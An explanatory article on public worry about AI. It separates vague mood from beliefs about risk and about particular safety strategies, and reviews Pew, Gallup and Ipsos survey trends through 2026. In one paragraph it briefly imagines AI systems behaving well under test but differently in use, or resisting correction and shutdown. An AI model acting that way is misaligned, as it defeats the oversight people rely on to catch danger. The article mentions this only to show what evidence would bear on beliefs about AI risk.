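# Public worry about AI and the future, and how it differs from belief in particular safety strategies

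## What a public mood is, and how it differs from belief in a strategy

A public mood is a lasting, widely shared feeling about how things are going, with no single object. Much of the public's unease about artificial intelligence (AI) seems to be of this kind. Someone may dislike where technology is heading without being able to say what harm they expect, from which system, or when. Researchers, companies and governments argue over particular measures for making AI safer. Believing that one of these measures would work is a view about cause and effect, which can be false in a way that a feeling cannot. A survey that finds widespread worry is therefore weak evidence that the public believes in testing, a pause, or any other remedy.

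Most of the debate about remedies concerns advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual tasks. Alignment is the problem of getting such systems to pursue the aims that the people responsible for them want them to pursue. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A safety intervention is a measure intended to reduce harm from AI, such as alignment research, testing before release, or a pause in development.

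### Moods and emotions

In everyday speech "mood" and "emotion" overlap, but people do distinguish them when asked. *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, by Beedie, Terry and Lane, compared answers from 106 people outside academia with 65 academic works. Among the laypeople, 65% mentioned cause and 40% duration. In the academic works, duration was the most common distinction (62%), followed by intentionality, or being about something (41%), and cause (31%). An emotion is usually described as short, with a trigger the person can identify, and a mood as longer, with no obvious source. The difference can be hard to feel because the two may be equally intense. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (2026), a review that draws heavily on sport, gives the example of an athlete who has been irritable for days from accumulated fatigue and then gets angry at an official's decision.

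Duration alone is a poor way to distinguish moods. Grzankowski and Textor point out in *Moods* that a person can be low for weeks but hardly experiences lowness while asleep. They prefer to distinguish moods by their diffuseness, an idea they trace to the psychologist Alexander Shand, who in 1914 compared a joyous mood to sunshine falling over everything. Philosophers dispute where this diffuseness comes from.

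Mitchell (2019), in *The intentionality and intelligibility of moods*, argues that moods are directed at a person's total environment, which they present in a good or bad light. Grzankowski and Textor reply that the size of the object cannot be what distinguishes a mood from an emotion. A person can be furious with everyone at a meeting, or with people in general, and the fury is still an emotion, with bodily signs such as a racing heart. They think a mood is a temporary disposition to have emotions. A disposition need not be about anything, just as superglue is disposed to stick to almost anything without being about anything. A man who has drunk a lot of champagne is similarly disposed to find things funny, though in a dark and empty room nothing may amuse him. Bonard, in *The Rationality of Mood*, argues instead that at least some moods do have objects, but the person is not conscious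 of them.

The dispositional view has two weak points. First, a spiteful character or an illness can also dispose someone to anger, but neither is a mood. Grzankowski and Textor leave this problem open, though they suggest that the answer lies in how moods start and stop. Second, other philosophers object that a mood feels like something and a mere disposition does not. Grzankowski and Textor reply that one state can be both a disposition and a feeling. For example, when someone strains to open a stuck jar lid, their hand is disposed to turn and they feel the strain.

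The view does explain one thing that is hard to explain on rival views. An ill-tempered man who is convinced that his dinner is perfectly good will find something else to complain about. If unease about AI works like this, people reassured about one harm, such as lost jobs, would still be uneasy and could start worrying about another. If Mitchell is right, the unease is already a vague judgment about the whole situation, and it makes sense to ask whether the situation warrants it.

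### Moods as a response to evidence

Moods can still be rational. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) review an experiment in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* in which people played for money and reported how happy they were as they played. Happiness depended on whether results beat expectations rather than on total winnings, and a smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. From this and related work, Eldar and colleagues propose that mood is a running summary of recent surprises. Their example is an animal looking for fruit. If several trees in a row hold more than it expected, the likely reason is something that affects all the trees, such as rain or season. A better mood leads the animal to raise its expectations for the whole area at once, instead of relearning what to expect from each tree. A low mood likewise lowers its expectations when fruit is getting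 scarce.

The mechanism can also go wrong. People can sense a trend where none exists, and a low mood makes the next result look worse than it was, which lowers the mood further.

Applying this to AI is speculative, because Eldar and colleagues built their model on rewards to individuals and list as an open question whether an anxious mood tracks a run of bad outcomes in the same way. Still, someone whom AI has unpleasantly surprised several times in a row may have good reason to feel generally uneasy well before they can name a harm. Mitchell makes the corresponding philosophical claim that some moods are intelligible and fitting responses to how the world appears. Hatzimoysis is more doubtful, at least about moods understood as background feelings, because it is unclear what standard anyone could use to judge such a feeling rational. Even if Mitchell is right, a mood provides limited information.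 The animal's low mood reflects a shortage of fruit, but it doesn't indicate whether to cross the river or store what is left.

### Three meanings of "public mood"

When applied to a population rather than a person, "mood" has at least three meanings, and only two of them involve feeling.

*What Are Public Moods?* (Ringmar, 2018) starts from the German word for mood, *Stimmung*, which comes from the verb for tuning an instrument. To be in a mood is to be more or less in tune with one's situation, and a public mood is how a public attunes itself to its situation. Ringmar distinguishes four publics: crowds, whose members copy one another's posture and expression; participants in games and ceremonies, who move together; audiences, who attend to the same thing even when they are far apart; and an entire age. Worry about AI would belong mainly to audiences and to the age. Ringmar's account of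 the age does not mention AI, but it is the easiest part to apply to it. In that account, when social change outruns a culture's habits and rules of thumb, as it did when nineteenth-century Europeans moved from farms to factories, people have no settled way of coping, and the strain shows up as a mood.

It is hard to see what evidence would count against this. Ringmar describes the 1950s as anxious and the 1970s as a time of lost hopes, admits that these labels are clichés and that others are possible, but offers no test for choosing among them. Ringmar also rules out questionnaires because a public mood is more than the sum of individual opinions, yet ends the article by proposing that social scientists ask the public "How are you?" Pollsters already do something close to that, such as the weekly mood tracker run by the British firm YouGov.

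In *From ‘I Think’ to ‘I Feel’*, Coleman (2023) reports interviews from May and June 2022 with five British politicians, four political broadcasters and three heads of polling firms, all of whom had recently spoken or written about "political mood". Nearly all of them paused when he asked what it meant. Some offered metaphors such as temperature, flavour and vibe. Others said what it was not (poll results, social media chatter) or gave an example, usually the anger over lockdown-breaking parties in government. One former Conservative whip thought there was no political mood, only groupthink among journalists and politicians. Coleman thinks such moods exist, and argues that an opinion is about something in the world, whereas "a mood engulfs the perceiver" before the person has formed any opinion for a pollster to record. Twelve interviews with people chosen for using the term can show how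 insiders talk, but not how many members of the public share a given mood, or whether they share one at all.

The third meaning, and the easiest to misread, is what the political scientist James Stimson calls "policy mood", a general disposition to support or oppose related groups of public policies. Stimson (2017), in *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion*, explains how he turns it into a yearly number for the United States. He uses 154 survey questions from 1952 to 2016, on topics such as health insurance and the gap between rich and poor. Pollsters drop old questions and add new ones as politics changes, so about two thirds of the combinations of question and year have no data, and standard statistical methods for finding a common factor fail.

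Stimson handles the gaps by comparing each question only with itself. For every question and year, he calculates left-leaning answers as a percentage of all left- and right-leaning answers. Differences in wording make these scores hard to compare across questions, so he uses the ratio between one question's scores in different years. If a question scores 46 one year and 50 the next, the ratio of the earlier score to the later is 0.92. He can then average the ratios from different questions. He sets the final year at 100, so an average ratio of 0.92 puts the year before at 92, and he works back to 1952 in this way. He then repeats the calculation forwards from 1952, averages the two series, and smooths the result to reduce sampling noise.

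The program gives more weight to questions that move with the others. It estimates each question's weight from how closely the question follows the index, recomputes the index, and repeats until the weights stop changing. A last step restores the percentage scale, so a score of 60 means the typical weighted question draws 60% left-leaning answers. For a varied set of policy questions, the common factor usually explains just under 40% of the movement in the answers. For eleven polling series on Donald Trump's job approval, it explained 88%.

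Coleman dismisses mood in this sense as "little more than a longitudinal aggregate of public opinion". That understates the method's value but correctly describes what the index contains. The index combines preferences about what government should do, so a frightened country and a calm one could get the same score. When it reached its most liberal reading up to that time, in 2018, the Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Mood Dataset Updated* (2019) described the shift as the expected "thermostatic" reaction to Trump's presidency, meaning that the public leans away from the direction of the government in office. That reading did not show whether Americans were anxious. The same method would work just as well on questions about worry, provided that pollsters had repeated them over the years, and would then show how far separate worries rise and fall together.

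### Worry, risk belief, policy preference and belief about a strategy

Public mood, in the sense that matters for AI, is close to what Ringmar and Coleman describe. Surveys measure it indirectly, through what individuals report, and the same questionnaire often collects very different kinds of answers.

| What a person has | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | The unease people report about AI, whether or not they can name a specific harm | "AI makes me uneasy." |
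| Risk belief | A judgement that a stated harm could happen or is likely to happen | "People will probably lose control of advanced AI." |
| Policy preference | Support for or opposition to a stated measure | "The government should make companies test advanced AI before release." |
| Belief about a strategy | The belief that a particular intervention, carried out by a particular actor, would reduce a particular risk | "Mandatory testing by a regulator would lower the chance of losing control of AI, because the tests would reveal dangerous behavior and the regulator could then block the release." |

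Different evidence bears on a mood and on belief in a strategy. Facts about AI can't show that the person in the first row is wrong about feeling uneasy, though they might show that the unease is out of proportion. Evidence about the speaker could undermine the report, such as evidence that the interviewer's wording prompted it, or that the unease came from one alarming headline and was gone by the next morning.

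Evidence can count against the belief that people will probably lose control of AI. That belief would look wrong if developers built systems better than experts in most fields, and those systems went on accepting correction and shutdown for many years, even when testers did their best to make them resist. Almost no record of good behavior would refute the weaker belief that people *could* lose control, so a survey that asks about possibility measures a different belief from one that asks about likelihood.

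A policy preference is not true or false in this way. Evidence can show that someone does not hold it firmly, for instance because they drop it as soon as the question includes a drawback. It can also show that the preference rests on a false premise, and the person must then decide whether other reasons are enough to keep it.

Any step in the belief about testing that comes after the word "because" could be wrong. An AI system might behave well under test and differently in use. The dangerous behavior might occur inside the company, before there is a release to block. The regulator might lack the staff to run good tests or the legal power to act on them. Any of these discoveries would count against the strategy, but the speaker could accept all of them and still be just as uneasy, just as sure of the risk, and in favor of testing.

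The first gap, between worry and risk belief, has been studied the most, with conflicting results. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between the two, even when people rated both for the same hazard. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* reports a closer tie. Its questionnaires went to 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts, whose worry depended largely on how probable they thought a harm was and largely explained how much they wanted someone to act. The type of hazard may explain part of the disagreement, since Sjöberg suggests separating abstract dangers, which people have to think about, from concrete ones that they can sense. Losing control of AI is presumably an abstract danger. But even a close correlation would not mean that one state follows from the other. An insurer can think a flood is likely without worrying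 about it, and many people fear flying even though they know accidents are rare.

Moving from a belief about risk to a policy preference requires judging which drawbacks are worth accepting. A person may think that losing control of AI is likely and still oppose compulsory testing, because they distrust the government that would run it or think it is too late. Surveys can hide this step. *Nudging in the time of coronavirus?* found a moderate correlation between perceived risk from COVID-19 and approval of measures against it. But its index of perceived risk averages how worried people were with how likely they thought they were to catch the disease, so the correlation cannot show whether approval was related to worry or to perceived likelihood. Responses to the separate items also differed. On a seven-point scale, respondents averaged 5.54 for the virus affecting many people and 3.89 for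 their own likelihood of getting sick.

People can support a measure without any idea of how it would work. They may back mandatory testing because they think powerful companies should answer to somebody, or because other industries face tests and it seems fair. Conversely, someone can be convinced that a ten-year pause would reduce the risk and still reject it because of the medical advances that would be lost. Health psychologists have long used the term "response efficacy" for the belief that a protective step works, and *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions and Intentions to Reduce Hazards* treats it as a variable separate from both worry and judged likelihood. A full belief about an AI safety strategy includes much more, such as a view about who would carry it out.

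### Who answers the survey

How well any of these answers represent a population depends on how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster invites people at random, for example by drawing home addresses, and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. This lets the pollster calculate the sampling error, which is roughly plus or minus three percentage points for a simple random sample of 1,000 people. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and often for small payments. Pollsters can weight the panel to match the country's mix of ages, education levels and regions, but they cannot easily correct for whatever made people join. This is a particular concern in polls about AI, because people who volunteer for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than people who would never do so. Probability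 samples have a milder form of this problem, because many of the people selected decline to answer.

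## How many people are worried about AI, and how that has changed

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. The most useful record comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, which has asked nearly the same question every year since 2021. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026.

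All of them belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a probability sample, and the sampling error is about two percentage points for the whole group. The last four columns of the table give the percentage of each age group who were mainly concerned.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned, 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
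| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Pew's question asks how people feel and doesn't name a harm, so the answers are closer to worry than to belief about risk. Few surveys ask about feelings. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) used a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023 and found that the vast majority covered what people know or believe about AI. It also found a shortage of good surveys that repeat the same questions over time. In Pew's series, though, someone who is faintly uneasy and someone who is terrified can give the same answer, and the phrase "daily life" probably makes people think of chatbots and automated customer service more than of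 advanced AI.

### The jump in 2023

Concern has risen by 15 points since 2021, 14 of them between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over the same year, the share with evenly mixed feelings fell by ten points and the share who were mainly excited fell by five. This suggests that most of the newly concerned previously had mixed feelings, although these totals don't show which individuals changed their answers. The four readings since 2023 are all within two points of each other, and sampling error alone could produce differences of that size.

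A change in Pew's wording probably does not explain the jump in concern between 2022 and 2023. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an Our World in Data article, Roser (2026) notes different wording only for 2021, and concern rose by just one point between 2021 and 2022. In 2021, Pew first explained that AI programs learn tasks people typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". It now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The old wording may have kept concern down in 2021, since recognizing speech is a harmless example.

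The obvious candidate for the cause of this rise is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. By the time of the 2023 survey, most Americans had had months to hear about it, and several well-known researchers had publicly warned that AI could be catastrophic. Whatever the cause was, it was probably not specific to the United States. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share who agreed rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stood at 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Ipsos has changed its list of countries over the years, which makes the size of the jump uncertain, but the trend is very similar to Pew's.

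People could have become worried by using chatbots or by hearing about them, and the differences between age groups suggest that hearing about them mattered more. Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and by 16 points among those aged 65 and over. Older people were slower to take up chatbots, so concern should have risen less among them if bad experiences with chatbots had been the main cause.

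The flat stretch after 2023 is more puzzling. AI systems improved enormously and many more people used them, so worry should have kept rising if it tracked the technology. Under the theory that mood is a running summary of recent surprises, worry should have faded as people got used to the new systems, unless the unpleasant surprises kept coming. The national figure neither rose nor fell, partly because it combines age groups whose worry was moving in opposite directions.

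### Young adults

In June 2026, Pew found that 55% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned about AI, up from 39% two years earlier. It was the first time Pew had found a majority in this group. The share who were mainly excited has fallen from 25% to 11% since 2021. In 2023, adults under 30 were 19 points less likely than people aged 65 and over to be mainly concerned, but the gap is now four points.

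Sampling error is larger for a single age group than for the whole sample, so the small dip in 2024 may not reflect a real change. The 16-point rise is much less likely to be sampling error. Some of it could come from turnover, since people who were 28 or 29 in 2024 have left the group and people who were 16 or 17 have joined it, but that replaces only about a sixth of the group. Unless the newcomers are very different from the people they replaced, most of the rise must come from young adults who changed their minds.

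A second survey found the same thing with a different question. The polling company Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who answered "more harm" rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Gallup also recruits its panel at random, which matters a good deal for this age group. Roser mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, 3% agreed.

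The fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 has had much less attention. Their concern has dropped in every survey since 2023, from 59% to 47%, and they are now the least concerned age group in Pew's data. Three successive falls are unlikely to be chance. People in this group may have found AI less disruptive than they had feared, but that would not explain why slightly older people are as concerned as they were in 2024.

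It is also unclear why worry has risen among the young, though their expectations of job losses have grown over the same period. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on Pew's most recent survey, of 5,273 adults in October 2026. More Americans now worry that AI is moving too fast, and many more than before expect it to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years. Young adults account for much of the increase in those expecting such harm.

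### Harm, benefit and trust in business

In Gallup's surveys of adults of all ages, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. Gallup surveyed 3,270 people in 2026, so the eight-point rise is well beyond sampling error. Pew's figure for concern, meanwhile, stayed between 50% and 52%.

The difference may come from what the two organizations ask. Gallup asks people to weigh AI's harm against its good, and they might have revised that judgment when chatbots turned out to be useful, while feeling just as uneasy about where AI was heading. That would fit the distinction between worry and beliefs about what AI does. But this is only one possible explanation, because the surveys also differ in their samples, their timing and the middle answer they offer. Gallup's 2025 results alone would have suggested that Americans were becoming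 more favorable toward AI, but Pew's showed no sign of this.

In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, trust fell more steeply, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Gallup's results suggest that unfamiliarity with AI does not explain why Americans have become more negative about it. The share who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Americans also think somewhat better of AI's abilities than they did, though not of its effects. More people still rate AI below humans than above them at most tasks, but fewer do so than in 2023. The share who think AI is worse than a person fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving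 medical advice.

### What a middle answer does to the totals

Only 9% of Americans told Pew they were mainly excited about AI, and only 9% told Gallup it does more good than harm. Both figures are low partly because both surveys offer a middle answer. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, and found that many people choose the middle when they can. Quinnipiac University instead had people choose between more harm and more good.

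| Survey | Negative (%) | Middle (%) | Positive (%) | Negative lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026: concerned or excited | 52 | 37 | 9 | 43 |
| Gallup, May 2026: harm or good | 39 | 52 | 9 | 30 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026: harm or good | 55 | none | 34 | 21 |

The Gallup and Quinnipiac polls are the best pair to compare, since both asked about harm and good, about six weeks apart. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered no middle answer, the negative share was 16 points higher than in Gallup's and the positive share 25 points higher. If the two samples are otherwise alike, this suggests that more of the people who gave Gallup's middle answer would pick good than harm when forced to choose. The comparison is rough, because people may answer a telephone interviewer differently from an on-screen form.

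That goodwill isn't enough to reverse the result. In Pew's survey, 52% are mainly concerned, while the mainly excited and the evenly divided together make up 46%, so concern would still lead even if everyone in the middle leaned toward excitement. In Gallup's survey, about four in five of the people in the middle would have to lean toward good for the two sides to be equal. The other two surveys, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, also found more negative views than positive ones, and in Pew's data concern outweighs excitement among both Democrats and Republicans.

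The margin between negative and positive views depends on how the question is worded. Roser calculates that the concerned now outnumber the excited by more than five to one in Pew's survey, up from about two to one in 2021. In Quinnipiac's poll, the negative side leads by only about eight to five. Both ratios are accurate, but quoting Pew's alone makes Americans seem more united against AI than they are. In the Ipsos survey, conducted for ABC News and *The Washington Post* in October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", which suggests that most people do not feel strongly about AI but that those who do are mostly negative.

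### Worry outside the United States

By Pew's measure, Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to the same question from 25 countries in spring 2025. In the median country, 34% of adults were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The share was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, followed by India, at 19%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). "Equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, and "mainly excited" was not the most common in any.

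Two larger surveys, each covering 37 countries, came out within a week of each other in September 2026 and seemed to conflict. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports Pew's finding that awareness of AI had grown, and that concern had also grown in some countries. Gallup's headline emphasized optimism, because more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of its 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), also notes high levels of worry in Western countries.

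The two sets of results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because people can expect AI to destroy jobs and still expect it to make their own lives easier. Gallup's own results show a similar gap, with majorities in 25 countries expecting AI to improve their daily lives but majorities in only 18 expecting it to be good for their country. The question about daily life also counted only people who had heard of AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 14% had heard nothing at all about it. Leaving these people out could make a population look more enthusiastic than it is, because in many countries those who have heard the most about AI are the most likely to be excited.

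Pew's question puts worry and excitement at opposite ends of one scale, so its middle answer combines people who feel both strongly with people who feel little of either. Ipsos avoids this problem by asking about nervousness and excitement separately. In spring 2025 it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. On average, 53% said that AI products and services made them nervous and 52% said they were excited about them, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, so at least some people said both. In Stanford HAI's version of the data, which differs by a point in places, the share who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, and nervousness also rose over that period.

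In Ipsos's surveys, people in North America and most of Europe report high nervousness about AI and low excitement. China and Indonesia are the most excited countries, and fewer than half of the people there are nervous. Some other countries rank very differently depending on the question. India was near the bottom of Pew's ranking for concern in 2025, but its nervousness rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country in the Ipsos survey. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), 40% of Gen Z respondents (those born from the late 1990s onward) in India called the dangers of AI "very serious", the same as in the United States, compared with 13% in China. A country may score low on "more concerned than excited" because its people are very excited about AI, even if they are also concerned.

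Translation and differences in how familiar people are with AI make such comparisons even harder. Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that wording that is clear and relevant in one country can confuse people in another. Gallup is now asking about AI in more than 140 countries, in partnership with Microsoft.

### Why some countries worry more than others

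Researchers have suggested several explanations for the differences between countries but have tested few of them well. National wealth is the simplest, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Lippert reports that concerns are especially widespread in high-income countries. GZERO Media (2026) describes a growing gap between countries in a Public First poll, with people in advanced economies worried about white-collar and entry-level jobs. But South Korea is rich and had the lowest concern in Pew's 2025 survey, and people in Singapore, which is even richer, are more excited than nervous.

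Ipsos links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. Outlook accounts for some cases that wealth does not, since a country's outlook doesn't always match its wealth. But the evidence is a correlation between national averages, and the influence could run in either direction, because people who already like AI may expect more from it.

Trust in government is another possible explanation. In the data that Stanford HAI collected, the United States had the lowest share of people who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31%. The average was 54%, with Singapore at 81% and Indonesia at 76%. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that within countries, too, people who are more enthusiastic about AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it. People who expect the authorities to deal with AI's problems have less reason to worry about those problems. But the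 same figures would appear if some populations were just more contented than others, both with AI and with their governments.

Researchers have directly tested whether the differences between countries come from who answers the surveys. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and these people might be keener on AI in any country. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work, and found much more trust in emerging economies than in most of Europe and North America. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. The survey studied trust and use among employees, so the result applies only indirectly to worry, but it makes it less likely that skewed samples fully explain the national differences.

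In 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that within many countries, older adults, women, people with less education and people who spend less time online were particularly likely to be mainly concerned. The gaps in Greece were among the widest. There, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. The figure was 52% for people who were online less often and 20% for those online almost constantly. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. These patterns do not hold between countries. For example, Americans are well educated and spend a lot of time online, but they are not among the least worried people in the world.

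In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited about it, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. A survey taken at one moment also cannot show whether learning about AI makes people more excited about it, because people who already like a technology read more about it. In the United States, Gallup has tracked familiarity and attitudes over time, and familiarity and negative views have both risen since 2024. Young adults there have become more negative about AI even as they have adopted it.

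## Whether the worry is one mood or many separate worries

If worry about AI is a single mood, people who fear for their privacy should also be more likely than average to fear job losses, faked election videos and robots in nursing homes, even though these harms have little to do with one another. Their answers should also change little from month to month. If people instead have separate worries, each with its own reasons, their views on privacy should be only weakly related to their views on jobs, and their answers should depend heavily on the subject.

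Worry about AI can be partly one mood and partly many separate worries. Americans could be far more pessimistic about AI's effect on privacy than on medicine, while the people most pessimistic about one are also the most pessimistic about the other. The surveys show roughly this pattern.

### Worries that go together

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 for its Pulse project. About half of them rated statements about AI from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). A statement that AI poses severe dangers averaged 1.2, and a statement that developers should speed up to gain the benefits averaged −0.3. Each person also rated one of two statements about ethics. The plain version, about problems such as biased algorithms and lost privacy, averaged 1.4. The other version put these problems ahead of more speculative harms and averaged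 1.0.

People who agreed with one risk statement were more likely to agree with the others and to worry about AI in general, and less likely to want to speed up AI development. Even people who agreed that ethics should come before speculative harms were more likely than others to agree that AI poses severe dangers. The public doesn't seem to see these two concerns as rivals, although campaigners have sometimes treated them that way. Some respondents probably agree with any statement a pollster gives them, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because they would have agreed with speeding up too. The shared feeling isn't necessarily strong, since 56% of adults in the same survey said they worried about AI only a little or not at all.

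*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) provides a more detailed test, reanalyzing the answers of 5,255 members of Pew's panel from August 2024. Pew had asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss. Each concern was associated with every other, at strengths between 0.33 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

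Rafe and colleagues then used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The three largest groups, which made up 89% of the sample, differed mostly in how concerned they were overall. If the worries were separate, one group should have been alarmed mainly about jobs, for example, and another mainly about privacy. One of the three groups was typically "somewhat concerned" about all six harms, another was "very concerned" about all six, and the third was more alarmed still. The remaining 11% had no typical answer and were the most excited about AI. Choosing four groups was partly a judgment call because the statistical fit kept improving up to seven, so small groups with a single dominant worry may exist.

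Other researchers have found that very different fears form a consistent scale. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 Americans about eight possibilities, including scam calls, over-policing, conscious robots, and kitten-shaped robots that teach kindergarten children to read. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people, was 0.87. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) surveyed 1,850 people about five risks: job losses, existential threats, military escalation, loss of control over our lives, and manipulation of voters. The alpha for those questions was 0.83.

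Alpha rises with the number of questions, so it can be close to its maximum of 1, as it is here, even when answers are only moderately correlated. If every pair of questions has the same correlation *r*, then for *k* questions alpha equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). By this formula, the average correlation is about 0.46 for Palm and colleagues' eight questions and 0.49 for the other five. If a single common factor produced these correlations, it would account for the same share of the variation in answers to each question, a little under half. The rest would be specific to each harm, or noise.

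Even that share is probably too high, because all the questions in each set used the same answer scale and some people habitually pick high or low numbers. In the Pew data, the six concerns were much less closely associated with three questions that had other answer formats (0.09 to 0.27), though those questions also covered different topics. For one of them, on whether regulation of AI has gone far enough, the association was at most 0.17, so how worried someone is only weakly predicts what they want the government to do.

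A high alpha also doesn't prove that a scale measures only one thing. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* describes a Turkish version of an AI anxiety questionnaire with an alpha of 0.94, but the 16 questions divide into four parts: learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, losing control of it, and unease about humanlike robots.

### How a general feeling could shape judgments

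Psychologists have proposed that people judge how risky or useful something is partly by how good or bad they feel about it, which is quicker than weighing the evidence. This shortcut, called the affect heuristic, could lead one feeling to produce many opinions. Someone with a bad feeling about AI would rate all its risks higher and all its benefits lower.

The idea came from the puzzling fact that people usually see riskier things as less beneficial. In the world, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, since societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested whether feeling was responsible. In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and alcohol. Half of them had about five seconds per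 rating, which left little time for analysis. For a typical item, the correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. But when the researchers calculated the correlation across items for each student, the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

In the second experiment, just over 200 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. But when a text shifted the rating it was meant to shift, the other rating moved as predicted in only 45% of cases. It did not change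 in 31% and moved contrary to the prediction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The result held, with one exception. Reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither the original experiment nor their replication shows that feeling is the cause. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", or they may infer one from the other.

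Evidence on AI fits the heuristic only in part. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 adults in Germany each rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Statements with higher average risk ratings tended to have lower average benefit ratings (r = −0.52). But that could reflect real differences between uses of AI. A system that monitors people's private lives may well be both more dangerous and less useful to them than one that diagnoses disease.

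A University of Wisconsin survey is harder to reconcile with a single feeling. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, grouped 2,519 Americans by their confidence in science. In the most confident group, 37% expected AI to be highly beneficial for society, compared with 18% of the least confident. The groups differed less on risk, with 48% of the most confident calling AI highly risky for society, compared with 53% of the least confident. If one feeling drove both judgments, the most confident group should have seen much less risk than the least confident.

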